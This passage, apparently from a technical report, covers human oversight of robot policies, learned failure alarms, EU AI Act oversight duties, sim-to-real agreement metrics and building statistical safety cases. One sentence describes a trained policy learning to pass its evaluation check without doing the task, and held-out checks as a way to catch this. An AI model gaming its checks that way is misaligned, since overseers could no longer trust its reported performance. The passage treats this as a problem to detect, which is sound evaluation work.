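The effect did not appear in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model. It returned in the fourth, but essentially disappeared when a message warned people that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the unusual flat.

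In these experiments, members of the public predicted prices without time pressure or a robot to stop. The researchers say results might differ with other models, tasks and users. The Minecraft experts were slower, which fits the idea that extra information has drawbacks, but that experiment did not test whether people caught errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reviews wider research in which people rely too much on automated systems and miss the systems' mistakes. It finds inconsistent benefits from training overseers or showing them a system's confidence, though it also cites cases in which operators did catch errors.

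A supervisor at the crossing in Tallinn could make a similar mistake. If the screen showed the crossing rule and a detector reading of "green", the supervisor might not look at the camera image, where the light was red. A display that showed only the camera image might work better at that moment. The third experiment suggests it might also help if supervisors judged the light themselves before seeing the detector's answer, although nobody in these studies tested this with a robot.

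Reading a model before release can still help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose their unusual flats by looking at the model's weights, which clearly showed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. A reviewer with time to think can likewise study a readable policy to work out where it will fail, then warn supervisors about those situations.

### Letting the robot ask for help

Software can monitor a policy continuously and call a person only when needed. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements with 20 people supervising a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. Participants also had to check objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch it all the time. In one ten-minute session they received no alerts. In another, a fixed rule raised an alert if, for example, the robot had moved less than 4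 centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third, a neural network determined when to alert the participant. It had learned from simulated missions when the robot was likely to stay stuck and when human help was likely to work.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by human help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
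| Workload rating (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust rating | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The differences in area and workload were clear, the difference in successful alerts was barely significant (p = 0.048), and trust did not differ significantly. People did better with the network even though anyone could read the fixed rule. A supervisor evidently doesn't need to understand how an alarm works to benefit from it, although whoever approves the alarm still has to test it. The study did not report how many problems the alerts missed. Most participants were novices, and the typical problem was a robot getting stuck, which leaves far more time to respond than an approaching bus does.

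*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes another kind of alarm, which monitors signals inside a robot's neural network. On a task with a stove, it caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. Half of its warnings came at least two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. On a task with two cups, it caught all six failures involving the second cup. It missed all four involving the first cup because those attempts ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned.

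The stove results correspond to a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. If 2% of episodes were heading for failure, only about 11% of the alarms would be warranted, a slightly smaller share than for the supervisor's stops in the delivery example. But eight successful attempts are far too few to measure a false-alarm rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 53%, so the monitor might be excellent or useless in deployment.

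### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
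- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override it;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* set new dates in July 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. For machinery, which includes many robots, the Commission must instead add requirements reflecting those of the AI Act to the machinery rules, and these are due to apply by 2 August 2028. In general, the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date.

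Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum hit rate or maximum false-alarm rate, so a provider has to decide how to show that oversight is effective. The experiments suggest that a manual, a clear display and a stop button would not be enough evidence. In Minecraft, people understood the agent better when they could see its decision tree, but experts worked more slowly with explanations. In the tunnel study, novices could intervene and were confident about doing so, but their help did not improve the robot's performance.

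Knowing about automation bias may not be enough either. The warning that helped people price unusual flats was about the particular flat they were pricing, not about relying on models in general. Software would have to recognise an unusual situation before it could give a robot's supervisor that kind of warning.

The robot also needs to be tested against the requirement for a safe state in the places where it will work. A delivery robot that halts immediately is probably safe on a pavement, but on a tram line the supervisor needs a control that moves it off the track.

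## How well simulated scores predict real performance

Before release, most of the evidence about a policy comes from simulated runs, so a reviewer may have to judge from a 95% success rate in simulation how well the policy will do on a real robot. Researchers study this by testing policies both in simulation and on real robots and comparing the scores. The scores often agree closely, but the usual measures of agreement leave out much of what a safety reviewer needs to know.

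### Where the reality gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference between a policy's average return J in simulation and in reality, |J(simulated) − J(real)|. A simulator with the wrong friction can still produce a small performance gap if the policy leaves a wide margin for error. Errors can also cancel out, for instance if simulated objects are too slippery but simulated cameras are too sharp. A small performance gap for one policy therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap for another.

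The reality gap has many sources:

- Dynamics: simulators usually treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid, while real joints flex and wear. Few simulators model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so a real motor may be weaker than the simulated one just when the robot accelerates hardest.
- Contact: real surfaces deform, stick and slip. Simulators use simpler rules to save computing time, so a grasp that holds in simulation may fail in reality.
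- Sensing: a simulated sensor may report something different from the real one in the same situation. If a simulator told a delivery robot the true colour of every traffic light, the robot would never misread one, as Starship believes its robot did in Tallinn.
- Appearance: Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, built scenes from phone scans and had to correct the colours, because the robot's cameras recorded them differently and this can affect a policy's performance.
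- Other agents: simulated people mostly follow set paths and react in simple ways. A policy trained among pedestrians who always step aside may come to depend on it.

Engineers can reduce some of these errors by measuring the real robot more carefully, but others will remain. Air turbulence, for example, is so sensitive to its starting conditions that even a perfect model could not reproduce a particular gust.

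### Ranking, success rate and kinds of failure

A simulator that works well for one purpose can work badly for others. A team choosing between two policies needs the simulator to rank them correctly. A reviewer deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to release needs it to predict the robot's real success rate. An engineer looking for weaknesses needs the simulated robot to fail in the same situations as the real one, and for the same reasons.

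Suppose a team tests four policies in both places:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If Sᵢ and Rᵢ are the simulated and real scores of policy i, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages, then

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²].

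A value of 1 means a perfect rising line and 0 means no linear relationship. Here r is 0.2325/√(0.2719 × 0.2100), or about 0.97.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, applies the same calculation to the policies' positions in the two rankings. With n policies and no ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where dᵢ is the difference between policy i's two positions. The simulator has swapped A and B, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

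Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also takes account of how much each ranking mistake matters. For each pair of policies, the violation Vᵢⱼ is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 if it doesn't. The measure takes each policy's worst violation and averages these:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ Vᵢⱼ.

A and B differ by 0.10 in reality, so MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.05. If the simulator had swapped C and D instead, ρ would still be 0.8, but MMRV would be 0.15 because C and D differ more in reality.

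These results are respectable, but B, which scored highest in simulation, fails 5% of the time there and 30% of the time in reality. None of the three measures would reveal this, because all three would stay the same if every simulated score were 0.2 lower. To judge the success rates, a reviewer has to look at the errors in the simulated scores, which average about 14 percentage points in this example.

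### Early comparisons

In 2020, Kadian and colleagues measured how well a simulator for navigating robots predicted real performance, and then improved its predictions. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) cites this work as evidence that users should check a simulator against paired real trials rather than trust it because it looks realistic. In 2024, SIMPLER applied the same idea to robot arms, focusing on differences between simulation and reality in how scenes look and how the robot responds to commands. Later researchers adopted its MMRV metric.

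### Learned simulators and rebuilt scenes

In a conventional simulator, engineers write the rules of physics. A learned world model instead uses a neural network trained on recordings of real robots to predict the next camera images from recent images and the robot's action. To test a policy, researchers show it a starting image, pass its chosen action to the world model, show the policy the predicted image, and repeat.

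*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies this way. Each run started from the first images of a real trial in RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies on real robot arms in many settings. GPT-4o, a language model that can also interpret images, used frames from each 30-second run to score it from 0 to 5. The whole test took about 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

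In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a separate, much smaller world model for each task. Each model needed about 600 recordings, which one person could collect in around six hours.

Other teams keep the physics engine but make the scenes more varied or realistic. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) provides over 230,000 simulated indoor environments. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) generates a simulated room from a panoramic photograph and varies its furniture, lighting and objects. Zhang, Sha and colleagues use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that software can draw from any angle. They model soft objects as masses joined by springs, and set the springs' stiffness to match a video of a person handling the object.

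| Study | Policies | Tasks and trials | Agreement with real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | RoboArena tasks, 4,186 simulated runs | r = 0.989, ρ = 0.970 |
| Kim and colleagues | Several, from two families | Picking up objects, compared with 752 real episodes; opening and closing, with fewer | r = 0.96 and ρ = 0.98 for picking; positive for the others, with wider error bars |
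| Lu and colleagues | 4 | 3 tasks at 4 levels of difficulty, each with 100 simulated and 20 real trials | r = 0.91 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 types, at several stages of training | 4 tasks, 20 starting arrangements each | Strong for all four; simulated scores slightly too high for three |
| Zhang, Sha and colleagues | 4 types, at several stages of training | 3 tasks: packing a soft toy, threading a rope through a clip, pushing a block | Strong, and clearly better than with IsaacLab, a standard simulator |

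Such close agreement is unlikely to be chance, and it appears across quite different kinds of simulator. But the figures are not directly comparable, and several features of the studies make them look more reassuring than they are.

### Few policies, far apart

A correlation is uncertain when it is calculated from only a few policies. The four policies in the worked example have a correlation of 0.97, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to almost 1. Eight policies with a correlation of 0.989 give a much narrower interval, roughly 0.94 to 0.998, if they are typical of the policies that people will test later.

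Correlation also depends on how much the policies differ in ability. Without D, the weakest policy in the example, r falls from 0.97 to 0.89, although the simulator is no less accurate about the other three. With only A and B, it is −1. Wang and colleagues and Zhang, Sha and colleagues both include half-trained versions of their policies. Including them makes the test fair for a developer who wants to know when to stop training, but it also makes a high correlation easier to achieve. A reviewer more often has to compare an old version with a new one that differs by a few points, and these correlations are little evidence of how well a simulator can do that.

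### Errors that averaging hides

Lu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real performance, using scores averaged over three tasks: setting out tableware, opening a microwave and folding cloth. Without the averaging, the correlation across all 48 pairs of results in their published success rates is about 0.80.

The simulator also overestimated success at folding cloth by an average of 19 percentage points and underestimated success at opening the microwave by an average of 13, so the errors partly cancelled out when averaged across the tasks. A reviewer could not correct both errors by subtracting a constant from every simulated score. In the worst case for cloth, a policy called SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of simulated attempts with an unfamiliar scene and garment, but in only 1 of 20 real attempts.

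The simulator predicted the ranking of the policies much better. Averaged over the tasks, its scores put the four types of policy in the right order at every level of difficulty, apart from one tie. In both simulation and reality, one type did better than another with unfamiliar objects but worse in unfamiliar scenes.

However, the simulated and real scores belong to different trained policies. Lu and colleagues trained the policies for the simulated tests on 100 demonstrations per task, and those for the real tests on 50 demonstrations by people controlling the robot. Their result therefore supports using the simulator to compare training methods, but it is weaker evidence that a simulator can predict the real performance of the particular policy a company intends to release. Zhang, Sha and colleagues avoid this problem by training every policy only on real demonstrations and testing it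 both in simulation and in the real world.

Real scores from only 20 trials are also uncertain. A robot that navigated between rooms found its target in 12 of 20 simulated attempts and 10 of 20 real ones, which Lu and colleagues call comparable. The 95% confidence interval for that difference of 10 percentage points extends about 30 points either way.

### Who scores the run, and how

The correlation of 0.989 depends partly on the judge and the scoring method, though it was high in all four combinations. When Jeon and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the judge with another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell to 0.944. When they counted only complete successes instead of using the six-point scale, it was 0.901 with GPT-4o and 0.876 with Gemini.

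GPT-4o also scored runs too high. In about 100 runs that people scored as well, it gave about one point more on average, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed. Newer models may be better judges, but a high correlation would not show whether they are, because adding one point to every policy's score leaves the correlation unchanged.

The six-point scale deals sensibly with a weakness of the world model. The generated images usually go wrong after the robot touches something, when the object may change shape or fall apart. Jeon and colleagues avoid blaming the policy for this by allowing a run to earn 4 points if the images break down once the robot has begun handling the right object. This helps to rank policies by how often they get that far, but such a run can't show whether the robot would have dropped or crushed the object.

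The scoring rule matters in conventional simulators too. Kim and colleagues count a simulated pick as successful if the robot lifts the object by one centimetre, while the real scores they took from RoboArena give credit for partial success. The two sets of scores can rank policies in the same order, but they measure slightly different things. The policies also sometimes completed a task and then undid it before time ran out, so their scores depended on whether success at any moment counted.

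Even the wording of the instruction can change the result. When Kim and colleagues used phrases that were common in the policies' training data, an older policy called π0 came within 1% of its successor, π0.5, but the gap was 14% with other phrases. A simulated comparison using only one kind of wording would mislead readers about how much the newer policy had improved.

### Testing a simulator on what it was built for

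A simulator may predict well on the tasks its developers used to build it and badly on others. Wang and colleagues trained a separate world model for each task, then chose starting arrangements like those in its training recordings. Zhang, Sha and colleagues fitted their simulated toy, rope and block to videos of the same objects. A factory that uses one robot for one job could reasonably do the same, but the results don't show how either simulator would handle a new object.

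Jeon and colleagues trained their world model on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, and tested it on RoboArena, which uses the same type of robot in other settings. They also edited the starting images to place the robot in a spacecraft, a mine, a nuclear facility and five other unusual environments. The policies' scores in these environments still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena scores. The researchers suggest that the method could support safe testing before robots enter such places.

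Changing the background hardly changed how the policies ranked inside the world model. But nobody tested the robots in a real mine or spacecraft, so this result doesn't support using the model to predict how policies would rank there. The stable ranking might mean the policies would rank the same way in a mine, or that the model doesn't represent what makes a mine difficult, such as dust on the camera.

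### Making simulated and real scores agree

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compares three simulators on the same nine tabletop tasks, using five policies that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The researchers changed the lighting or image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object the robot had to handle. They ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The table gives averages over the kinds of change that each simulator supports.

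| Simulator | ρ | r | MMRV | Correct about the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 | 3 of 4 kinds of change |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 | 3 of 4 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 | 2 of 3 |

These correlations are much lower than those developers report for their own simulators. SIMPLER, which its developers designed to match real results, did worst. The absence of two of the nine tasks and the test with unfamiliar objects may partly explain this, but the result suggests that a simulator that predicts real performance well for some robots and tasks does not do so for others.

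The differences between the simulators are uncertain. A random ordering of five policies would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more with the real ranking about 12% of the time. Each real success rate comes from about 45 runs and has a standard error of around 7 points, so the real ranking may be wrong in places too. REALM and VLA-Arena were equally useful for a team that only wanted the best policy, because both ranked π0.5 first under every kind of change.

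REALM was clearly better at showing what made the policies fail. The researchers measured this with a score for each kind of change:

sensitivity = (best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate).

Suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time under new lighting, 55% with new wording, 45% with a new layout and 30% with new objects. On a scale from 0 for the least harmful change to 1 for the most harmful, its sensitivities are 0, 0.17, 0.5 and 1. On the real robot, new objects lowered success the most on average (1.00), followed by layout (0.68), wording (0.24) and lighting or image quality (0.01). In simulation, REALM gave the same order. VLA-Arena gave layout 1.00 and new objects only 0.30, so a developer relying on it would probably have worked on the wrong problem first. Even simulated sensitivities that matched the real ones perfectly would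 show only which changes cause failures, not whether the robot misses the object, drops it or knocks over something else.

A policy may also fail in a simulator just because the images look unfamiliar. To reduce this effect, the researchers trained the policies a little further on demonstrations from REALM. The average rank correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875 and MMRV halved to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the pattern of weaknesses in simulation matched the real one less closely than with no extra training, perhaps because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks and ignore changes such as new wording.

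Further training creates a new policy, though, so a reviewer should check that the simulated score still applies to the policy the robot will run. The researchers also found the best number of demonstrations by comparing the results with real scores. A team without real scores could not do this, and a team with them should confirm its choice on other tasks.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the banana in a picking task with five other objects, including a carrot and a hot dog. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies stayed the same. The experiment covered only one task, but its result is consistent with those from WorldComposer, where the ranking was also more reliable than the success rates.

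### Decisions that simulated scores can support

A team can reasonably use a simulator to discard weak candidate policies if someone has checked it against real trials on similar tasks with a similar robot. Wang and colleagues rightly claim only that a policy which does much better in their simulator is likely to do better in reality. They don't extend this claim to small differences, which take many real trials to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between real success rates of 80% and 70%, a team would need about 290 runs of each policy.

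Simulation also helps engineers decide what to test on the real robot. When Kim and colleagues blocked the simulated camera on the robot's wrist, the success rate of π0.5 fell to 2%, while blocking the outside camera reduced it to 20%. An engineer can check this on a real robot by taping over each camera, which would take only an afternoon if the finding turned out to be an artefact of the simulator.

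The evidence does not support quoting a simulated success rate as the real one. A team could combine simulated and real trials into a single estimate, but it would still need real trials of the task being evaluated. These studies also do not show that simulators predict rare failures, since most included too few real trials to observe any.

A success rate also does not measure harm. A robot that breaks a glass while reaching for a cup may still score a success by lifting the cup a centimetre. If a reviewer is worried about broken glasses, the team has to count them in both simulation and real trials and compare the counts.

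Nearly all of these results come from robot arms handling household objects, and all the policies were neural networks. A company that wanted to use simulation to approve a delivery robot would have to collect its own evidence. It could replay junctions in simulation where its robots have misread a light, and check whether the simulated detector makes the same mistakes there. If it doesn't, a perfect simulated record at crossings is very weak evidence of how the robots will perform at real ones.

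## From test results to a safety claim

Suppose a delivery robot completes 98% of its trips, both in simulation and on real streets. The simulator predicted the success rate correctly, but a reviewer still doesn't know whether the robot is safe. A safety claim names a harm, the conditions in which the robot will work, and a limit on how often the harm may happen. For example, a developer might claim that on its approved routes, the robot drives onto the crossing at fewer than 1 in 100,000 red lights. A success rate doesn't establish such a claim, because the test may count a harmful run as a success or leave out the conditions that cause the harm. Serious failures may also be too rare to appear in a few hundred runs.

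### Successful runs that break a safety rule

In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) describe a tool that scores simulated runs against specifications in signal temporal logic. It lists the quantities that a simulator can report, such as the force on a robot's finger, and calculates the satisfaction margin of each specification while the policy runs. They tried it on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks for robot arms.

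In one task, the robot turns on a stove and puts a coffee pot on it. The policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 runs, and another policy, π0.5, succeeded in all 50. The researchers added a rule that contact forces on the robot must stay below 140 newtons, based on a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. OpenVLA-OFT broke this rule in 42 of its 49 successful runs and π0.5 in 47 of its 50, always while one of the robot's fingers was pressing the stove's button.

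Most of these violations were brief, so the researchers wrote a second rule that allowed short peaks. The force had to stay below 280 newtons, and any force above 140 newtons had to drop below 140 again within half a second. Only 15 of the 49 successes and 12 of the 50 broke this rule. The share of successful runs with a violation fell from 90% to 27% because the rule changed, not the robots' behaviour. Neither figure is an injury rate, since the robot was pressing a button and not a person. Someone who knows the stove and the kitchen has to decide which forces matter, and the success rates alone did not show that this decision was needed.

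A success check can also stop too early. OpenVLA-OFT put two mugs on two plates in 47 of 50 runs, according to LIBERO's check, which accepts a run as soon as the mugs are in position. When the researchers let the policy continue for one more second, the mugs stayed in position for that whole second in only 16 of the 47 runs. In one run, the mug touched the plate while the robot was still holding it, and the robot then lifted it again. In some of the other 31 runs, the robot might have put the mugs back in position later, so 16 out of 50 isn't a corrected success rate.

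The check was too strict with π0.5, which failed five of its 50 attempts at the same task. In all five, both mugs were resting on their plates, within 4 millimetres of counting as a success. Accepting them would put π0.5 level with a policy that had seemed better. Mensah and Kress-Gazit chose these cases to show what their tool can do, so the cases don't indicate how common such errors are. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, reports a related problem. The benchmarks that score safety separately from success all show that policies which complete more tasks are not safer.

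### When the scene changes during a task

Most simulated tests set up a scene and then leave it unchanged, while a real street or kitchen keeps changing. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) measured how much this matters with 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. Both runs in a pair have the same starting state, and the robot takes the same actions until its arm gets close to a chosen object. One run then continues normally, while the other is altered, for example by moving the target, shifting the camera, adding sensor noise or introducing an obstacle. Comparing the two outcomes shows the effect of the change.

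Changing the scene lowered the success rates of all 14 policies by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. The best policy, MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. This drop understates the disruption, because 264 new successes offset some of its 1,336 new failures. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, from 26.1% to 15.0%, but it failed 56.1% of the runs it had completed before the change, the largest share of any policy, compared with 20.8% for MolmoAct2.

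Moving the target hurt 11 of the 14 policies more than any other change did, while new lighting usually did much less harm. Sensor noise cut the success rate of a policy called Fast-WAM from 43.4% to 0.3%. If such noise affected one run in 100, Fast-WAM's overall success rate would fall only to about 43.0%, and a reviewer looking at the average would probably miss the problem.

Adding an obstacle reduced success by only 1.8 to 8.3 points. But the benchmark scores only task completion, so a robot that knocked the obstacle aside and finished the task would presumably still be counted as a success.

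These figures also don't predict how often robots will fail in use. The benchmark includes 1,000 pairs for each of eight kinds of change, but those changes won't be equally common in real homes. A team that wants a prediction has to estimate how often each change happens where its robot will work, and check the simulated effect on the real robot.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot has an unknown probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

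(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, a reviewer can therefore say only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A robot that fails on average once in 200 runs has a 22% chance of completing 300 without a failure. If one run fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 runs.

The delivery robot's claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000 red lights would need 300,000 red lights without a failure. For road deaths the number is far larger. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated it in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance needed to show a lower rate is

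3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use and that the policy stays the same. Three hundred trips past one junction on sunny afternoons provide little evidence of safety at other junctions at night. After retraining the policy, the team must either start counting trials again or explain why the earlier ones still apply.

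A simulator can run a million crossings cheaply, but the resulting limit of 3 in a million applies only to the simulated city.

Testers can use fewer trials if they concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose one red light in 1,000 has an illuminated advertisement beside it. If the robot stops correctly in 3,000 representative trials at such lights, its failure rate there is below about 0.1%. These lights then contribute fewer than one failure per million red lights. Random testing would need three million red lights to establish the same limit. But the team must know how often such lights occur, and it still needs evidence that the robot rarely fails at the other 999.

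### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Teams can also combine a large number of simulated trials with a small number of real ones. For some of the simulated trials, they set up the same situation with the real robot, which gives them pairs of results. The estimate is then

real success rate ≈ average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired simulated and real trials, it succeeds 90 times in simulation and 78 times in reality. The average difference is therefore −0.12, and the corrected estimate is 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78, or 78%. The real trials alone give the same estimate, so the only possible benefit of adding the simulated runs here is a smaller margin of error.

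That depends on how often the two results in a pair disagree. Each difference is −1 if only the simulated run succeeds, +1 if only the real one does, and 0 if they match. If there are 12 disagreements, all in the same direction, the variance of the differences is 0.12 − 0.12² = 0.1056. The 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(0.1056/100 + 0.09/10,000) ≈ 0.064,

where 0.09 is the variance of the simulated results. If there are 22 disagreements, 17 in one direction and 5 in the other, the average difference is still −0.12 but the variance rises to 0.2056.

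| Evidence | Estimate | 95% margin | Real trials that would give the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real trials alone | 78% | 8.1 points | 100 |
| Combined, pairs disagree 12 times | 78% | 6.4 points | About 160 |
| Combined, pairs disagree 22 times | 78% | 8.9 points | About 83 |

With the less accurate simulator, the team would have done better to ignore the simulated results. This could happen even if the simulator ranked policies perfectly, because the correction depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials of one policy.

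Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this method to a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They used a stricter calculation than the one above, so the stated confidence holds even for small samples. Their first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on about 120 objects. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulated objects, the full width of the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.160 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach that narrower width than real trials alone would have required.

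For a second policy, a version of π0, the saving was just over 20% when the objects could start in any of four positions. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the saving disappeared. The policy did well from the other three, and the simulator could not predict the small differences between them. The correlation between paired results fell from 0.59 to −0.05, although the robot, policy and simulator were the same. A team can't assume that a simulator that saved trials in one test will save them in the next.

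More simulation doesn't remove the need for real trials. When Badithela and colleagues reused their simulated objects to imitate much larger samples, their main method gained almost nothing beyond about 5,000 simulated trials, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

This limit is severe for rare failures. If all 100 pairs in the earlier example had agreed, the formula would give a margin of only 0.6 points. But 100 pairs without a disagreement show only that fewer than about 3% disagree, by the same reasoning as for failures. The real robot could still have a serious failure in one run out of 50 that never appears in the simulator. The combined estimate is useful for average performance, but with only 100 real trials it can't provide evidence about events that happen once in 100,000 runs.

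### Who judges all those runs?

Evaluators usually need software to identify the failures among 10,000 simulated runs. Wan and colleagues divide methods of judging robot behaviour into four groups. They compare each group's credibility, meaning how much a good score reveals about the task, with the resources it needs and how early and often it can produce a result.

| Who or what judges | Cost of a verdict | Main weakness |
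|---|---|---|
| A person | High | People can be inconsistent, and they can judge only a small sample |
| Written rules or formal specifications | Low, once the necessary measurements are available | The rule or the measurements may be wrong |
| A separate trained model | Low | It may make mistakes on unfamiliar robots or situations |
| The policy's own signals, such as its uncertainty | Lowest | The policy may be confident about a mistake |

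The survey finds that methods that give verdicts more easily are generally less credible. This is an interpretation of a varied literature, not a measurement of all 150 methods on one scale. Written rules are a partial exception, because they can be both easy to use and very reliable when the rule and the measurements are right. Still, the easiest check is a poor choice as the only evidence in a safety review.

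A set of test runs with no reported failures is also weaker evidence of safety if the software judging the runs misses some failures. If the software detects only half of all failures, 300 runs with no reported failure show that the true rate is below about 2%, not 1%. To estimate how many failures the software misses, people have to label a sample of runs that contains real failures and resembles the runs the software will judge. In one case the survey describes, one automated judge was eight percentage points less accurate on videos generated by a world model than on recordings of real robots.

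The problem gets worse if the developers also used the check to train the policy, because the policy may have learned to pass the check without doing the task. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the trained policy with several checks that weren't used in training. If its score improves a lot on the training check but not on the others, the improvement probably isn't real. They also point out that retraining invalidates the correction used to combine simulated and real trials, because the new policy may reach situations where the simulator has different errors.

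### Making the argument explicit

A safety case brings this evidence together. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, defines it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. A much simplified one for the delivery robot might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On its approved routes, the robot drives onto the crossing at fewer than 1 in 100,000 red lights |
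| Argument | It can do so only if its detector misreads the light or its policy ignores the detector, and both are rare enough |
| Evidence | A proof that the policy never sets off when the detector reports red, and tests of the detector at real junctions by day and night |
| Assumptions | The test junctions represent the approved routes, the signals will not change, and the tested software is the version on the robot |

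Setting the case out like this makes it easier to challenge. The argument depends on there being only two ways to fail, but a reviewer who knows how the robot works might think of a third. The light may turn red after the camera takes a picture but before the detector has processed it and the motors have started. Neither the proof nor the detector tests would reveal this, so the team has to measure the delay and add it to the case.

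The team has to check the numbers just as carefully. If the detector reports green at one red light in 10,000 and the policy always trusts it, the robot will go on red ten times as often as the claim allows, whatever the proof shows about the policy. The team might add a second detector that looks for moving cross traffic, and let the robot go only if both detectors indicate that it can. Suppose each detector makes no dangerous mistakes in 1,500 tests, which puts its error rate below about 1 in 500. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong at fewer than 1 in 250,000 red lights, which would support the claim with relatively few tests. The team has to test whether the errors are independent, because bright sunlight, for example, might blind both cameras at once.

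One way a reviewer's understanding of the policy can contribute is by suggesting hazards to test. If the readable part of the policy shows that the robot sets off whenever the detector reports green, with no other check, the reviewer knows that anything that looks like a green light is dangerous. The team can then test advertisements, reflections and signals meant for cars. The researchers who found the Pong shortcut similarly used a readable policy to decide to hide the opponent's paddle.

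Understanding a policy can also support the argument that untested conditions resemble tested ones. No team can test every junction in every kind of weather. Suppose the policy uses only the reported colour, the distance to the kerb and the width of the road. Shop fronts and parked cars then can't affect its decision unless they change one of those three inputs. If the inputs at a new junction fall within the tested range, the earlier results are good evidence about how the policy will behave there. The argument doesn't extend to the detector, which receives the whole camera image and could react to anything in it.

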